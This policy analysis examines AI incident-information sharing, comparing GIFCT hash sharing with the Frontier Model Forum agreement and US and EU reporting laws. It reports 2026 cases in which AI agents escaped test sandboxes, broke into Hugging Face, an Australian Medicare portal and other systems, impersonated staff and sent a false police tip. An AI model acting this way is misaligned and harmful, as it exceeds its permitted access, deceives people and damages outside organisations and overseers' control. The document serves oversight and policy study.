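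Wildeford defends voluntary commitments on the grounds that they can acquire legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. Suppose the accord's six signatories all hire auditors and act on their findings. If an AI agent from a seventh developer with no auditor then disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could argue that a reasonable developer would have hired one. That argument would be much weaker if the signatories' audits were superficial. Wildeford doubts, however, that there will be time for AI to move gradually from promises to standards to law, as aviation did.

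Pledges can also apply across borders. More than 50 governments support the Christchurch Call, while an EU removal order has no force in Indonesia. GIFCT's members can share a hash worldwide without having to settle which country's definition of terrorism applies. The Seoul commitments brought in companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, which no American statute could have compelled to sign. But the Chinese signatories missed the deadline for publishing frameworks, and the 2026 accord includes no foreign company. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so it gives Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon duties that they do not have under the accord.

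## Whether incident sharing can work for AI as it does for hashes

A law can compel an AI company to report a failure, but the report protects other companies only if they receive it in a form they can use. Hashes are unusually easy to use, unlike most information about AI failures. The channels that companies and lawmakers had built for sharing such information got their first serious test in 2026, when agents from four leading developers entered outside systems.

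### What makes a hash cheap to share

When a company shares the hash of an attack video, it has already identified the video, and it reveals little and admits no fault. Other members' software can then find matches automatically. AI developers have four main kinds of safety information to share, and each lacks some of these advantages.

| What a company shares | Is the item already known? | Does it reveal little? | Can a machine test for a match? | Is the sender free of blame? |
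|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of an attack video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse pattern | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Vulnerability | Yes | No | Yes, by trying it | Partly |
| Dangerous capability | Partly | No | Partly, by repeating the test | Mostly |
| Misbehaviour by its own model | No | No | No | No |

If a fraud ring uses one company's chatbot to write messages to its victims, the company can send other companies the ring's email addresses, which their software can search for. It can also describe what the ring asked for, but the ring can reword its requests, so someone has to judge whether a new conversation belongs to the same scheme. The warning may name innocent people, and if it leaks, the ring may learn how the company caught it. Misuse is still the easiest of the four to talk about, because the wrongdoers are outsiders.

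One vulnerability that developers might share is a jailbreak, wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Another developer can immediately test it on its own model. In that respect it is more useful than a hash, which can only find copies. But a leaked jailbreak is more dangerous than a leaked hash, which harms almost nobody, because anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can use it. The developer that shares it also reveals a weakness in its own product, though its competitors probably have similar weaknesses.

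A developer may also discover that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Competitors would want to know, since their own models may soon be able to do the same. If the developer shared its test, they could check theirs, but a detailed test of weapons knowledge can itself be dangerous, and the result would reveal how good the developer's next product will be. After disclosing the finding, the developer may have to explain why it is still releasing the model, even though it has done nothing wrong.

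None of the advantages of hash sharing apply when a company's own model misbehaves. The company may not know for weeks that an agent has entered someone else's system. Other developers then have nothing like a hash to match, and a useful report exposes the company's methods and its fault. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Mission Local reported.

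### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to GIFCT is the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, is one of the two academics who recommended wider rules for GIFCT's database. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) listed the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information voluntarily, after about a year of work with lawyers on its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

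The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

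Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. This should reassure a company that wants to warn its competitors without helping them build better products. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who learns what a rival's unreleased model can do will still know it when planning their own company's next model.

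An agent's break-in doesn't fit neatly into any of these three categories. A member could report it as a capability of concern, since it involves hacking and autonomy. But that category covers what a model can do, and the other two mostly cover what outsiders do to a model. None of the Forum's published examples involves a company's own model disobeying its instructions during a test. The agreement therefore best covered the information that companies had least reason to hide.

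The Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of warnings, which companies sent them or how long they took to arrive. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had written in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear, and they remain so. GIFCT at least publishes how many hashes its members share and which attacks led to an alert.

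*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post based on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the most specific account of the agreement in use. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models. A blog post is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the three companies would cooperate on this, because the culprits were outsiders and all three stood to lose money.

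The Forum also does not include Nvidia and SpaceX, two signatories of the 2026 accord. It plans to test sharing with other frontier developers, but *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an alliance's plan for a competing channel, the "Shared AI Findings Exchange". A second exchange could reach companies the Forum doesn't, but a developer that belongs to only one might miss a warning sent through the other.

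### Reporting that the law requires

Few AI companies regularly reported incidents before the law required it. In December 2025 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied did so. California, New York and Illinois have since made some reporting compulsory, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and so has the European Union.

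| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour deadline, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
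| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
| In force in summer 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |

The American laws cover few events, though their deadlines look strict. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the RAISE Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control over a model also counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. California's thresholds are similar, although its law also covers some dangerous deception by a model outside a test. A state official told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.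 The agents had come from a safety evaluation, and nobody was hurt.

Both laws also set a threshold for how much computing a developer used to train its model. As of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other developers may have passed it since then or without saying so, but it was not clear from public information whether California's reporting duty applied to Anthropic, Google or Meta. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

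California also requires the largest developers to send its emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the provision). These summaries, which the public can't read, could alert officials before anyone gets hurt, but only if the company recognises the risk.

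The reports do little to warn other developers. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Other AI companies are not on that list, so they would have to wait for the yearly summary, which must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's security. The law is designed to inform the government, and its reports would be a poor substitute for GIFCT alerts.

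The EU's rules reached further in practice. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require outside investigations of incidents or make developers share what they learned with the industry.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

The table lists the main cases in the order the public learned of them. It draws mostly on an Associated Press chronology, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). A dash means the chronology doesn't date the break-in.

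| Developer | System entered | Date of entry | How the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | Days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | – | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | – |
| Meta | One company | – | Meta announced it on 5 August | – |
| OpenAI | A German wiki | May | Reuters reported it in early September | Over three months |
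| Google | Three companies | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked | About four months |
| OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September | 97 days |

In the best-known case, the victim, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other victims apparently noticed nothing. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and then contacted the organisations concerned.

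Outsiders found several more incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

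OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than anyone else, and in September it announced six more, along with plans for a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). But it seems to have known about the German wiki for months before the case became public, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. Google confirmed its break-ins only after a journalist asked. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses few incidents has well-behaved agents or isn't looking hard. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

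### The Medicare portal

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the easiest to time, because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence of events. An internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, entered the portal early on 19 June and retrieved some data that wasn't public. The government said the agent did not access any personal information.

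OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

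Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, and described the hack in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His complaint is fair, but his government accounts for 14 of the 97 days. GIFCT's crisis protocol would have helped with those 14 days, because it gives companies a named contact who expects their call.

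A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. California's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have saved 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, because OpenAI's monitoring had failed and the company didn't yet know there was anything to report.

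### Whether sharing prevented a repeat

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, had signed its agreement more than a year before these break-ins became public. They may have warned one another privately, but no public account describes a developer learning of a case through the Forum. The agreement also did not stop agents from escaping at one member after another.

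Public disclosure seems to have worked better, at least for finding incidents that had already happened. Anthropic announced its cases nine days after OpenAI did, and Meta followed within a week. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted at least some of the searches.

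Several of these cases also had a common cause. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, a start-up that tests models for security risks. Irregular said that Meta's break-in involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. This weakens the objection that AI failures are never copies of one another. The agents behaved differently, but the environment had the same fault, and any other client could have checked for it once someone described it. Engineers could share descriptions of such faults almost as easily as hashes, by sending a short list of settings to inspect and signs to look for in the logs.

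Google's agents had escaped in May. A prompt warning from Google or Irregular might have spared others, but neither is publicly known to have noticed that early. Irregular was best placed to alert everyone because it worked for all three developers, but the Forum's agreement is between its six members and doesn't include contractors.

Similar behaviour continued after the summer's publicity. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another testing company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research institute Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data (Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*). This shows that the lesson had not reached everyone who runs such tests, but it doesn't prove that sharing is useless, because a warning that works leaves no incident to count. Matias and Zhang see a wider gap, since anyone can download an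 open model and run agents with it. An agreement among six developers would not cover such use, and researchers in Toronto have shown that open models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

### Four proposed remedies

Legal protection would address the company's fear that reporting will get it punished. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed in 2024 that the law shield developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI wants governments to try this on a small scale. But a company could then escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it, leaving the victim to pay. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by barring courts from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting the victim sue over the break-in and obtain the company's logs.

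Employees need protection too, because they may know about an incident that their managers would rather not report. SB 53 protects some of them, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law allows employees to send such reports to a confidential government office, which addresses much of employers' possible objection that staff may disclose trade secrets or misread a harmless test.

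The idea that people most often borrow from aviation is a neutral body that receives incident reports. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of such near misses on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

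*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another agency to receive reports as a central question for AI as well. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing a company's name from a report about an unusually capable agent would fool very few people in the industry. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to prevent the next crash, because they might be on the plane, whereas an AI company that stays silent may lose nothing if a competitor repeats its mistake. A neutral receiver would therefore probably work better for reports from individual engineers than from companies.

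Antitrust clearance would assure competitors that they can exchange information without being accused of collusion. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The Forum reports that its members already share information in compliance with antitrust law, so the lack of clearance can't be the main obstacle to sharing jailbreaks. Clearance may matter more if companies want to discuss delaying a dangerous model. But broad clearance for such talks could also let them agree to hold back products for commercial reasons or shut out a rival. The authorities could limit clearance to named kinds of technical information, but then it would add little to what the Forum does now.

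A common severity scale would help companies and governments decide which of tens of thousands of events deserve attention. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 0 to 7, on which Three Mile Island is a 5. AI has no agreed scale, and as of July 2025 it had no agreed definition of an incident. But a scale based on harm could underrate dangerous events. It would rate the Medicare break-in low because the damage was small, although the break-in showed that an agent given an ordinary research task might hack a government. Companies would also be rating themselves, unless an outsider checked the ratings.

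OpenAI has offered its own definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare one. It would probably miss a July case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, because no security control or secret was involved. The police system marked the tip as spam, but another false tip might reach a detective.

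GovAI would go further and make companies report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and it would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The number of incidents under investigation in September supports the concern about volume, but the case for voluntary sharing looks weak after journalists and victims exposed so much over the summer. A compromise would be to require a full report whenever an agent enters an outside system and only a quarterly count of lesser events.

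The Forum also argues that sharing information with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That risk is real, but private sharing can also displace other disclosure. The American nuclear regulator withheld public safety notices because the industry's institute had already sent private ones, and an AI company could similarly treat telling its competitors as a substitute for telling the government or the victim. The duty to report could instead depend only on what happened, regardless of whether the company had shared the information.

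Several of GovAI's other proposals address problems that these four remedies do not solve. Developers would have to keep specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Transluce and the Canadian government. Serious incidents would lead to independent investigations. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, and they agreed not to judge the company's response.

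### One incident through two channels

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent gets out of a contractor's faulty test environment, enters a university's computers and copies unpublished research. The agent's developer finds out on 3 March. Two of the developer's competitors use the same contractor.

In a channel modelled on GIFCT, the developer calls the forum that day. The forum's board approves an alert within hours, and members receive a description of the faulty setting and of the traces an escaped agent leaves in the logs. One competitor fixes the setting before its next test. The other searches its logs and finds that its own agent escaped in February. The forum tells the government that it has issued an alert. But the second competitor does not have to tell anyone what it found, and nobody has to tell the university. The process also depends on the developer making the first call, which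 its lawyers may advise against.

Under the state laws, the developer reports nothing to California or New York, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Suppose instead that the agent also disables equipment at the university's hospital, a patient is injured, and the model is large enough for the laws to cover. If the developer recognises the injury on 3 March, it must report to New York by 6 March and to California by 18 March. Officials can demand answers, and the developer risks a fine if it stays silent. But the two competitors learn nothing from the state and go on using the faulty environment. The first official summary to mention the case might appear in January 2028, without the developer's name and perhaps without the detail the competitors needed.

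Lawmakers could join the two channels by splitting the incident report. The developer would have to tell the victim and the government about any entry into an outside system, whether or not it caused injury. One page would list only the settings that other developers and testing companies need to check, and the government would have to forward that page to them within a day. Competitors would often guess who had sent it, but they would still have the list, which is the part of an AI incident that most resembles a hash.
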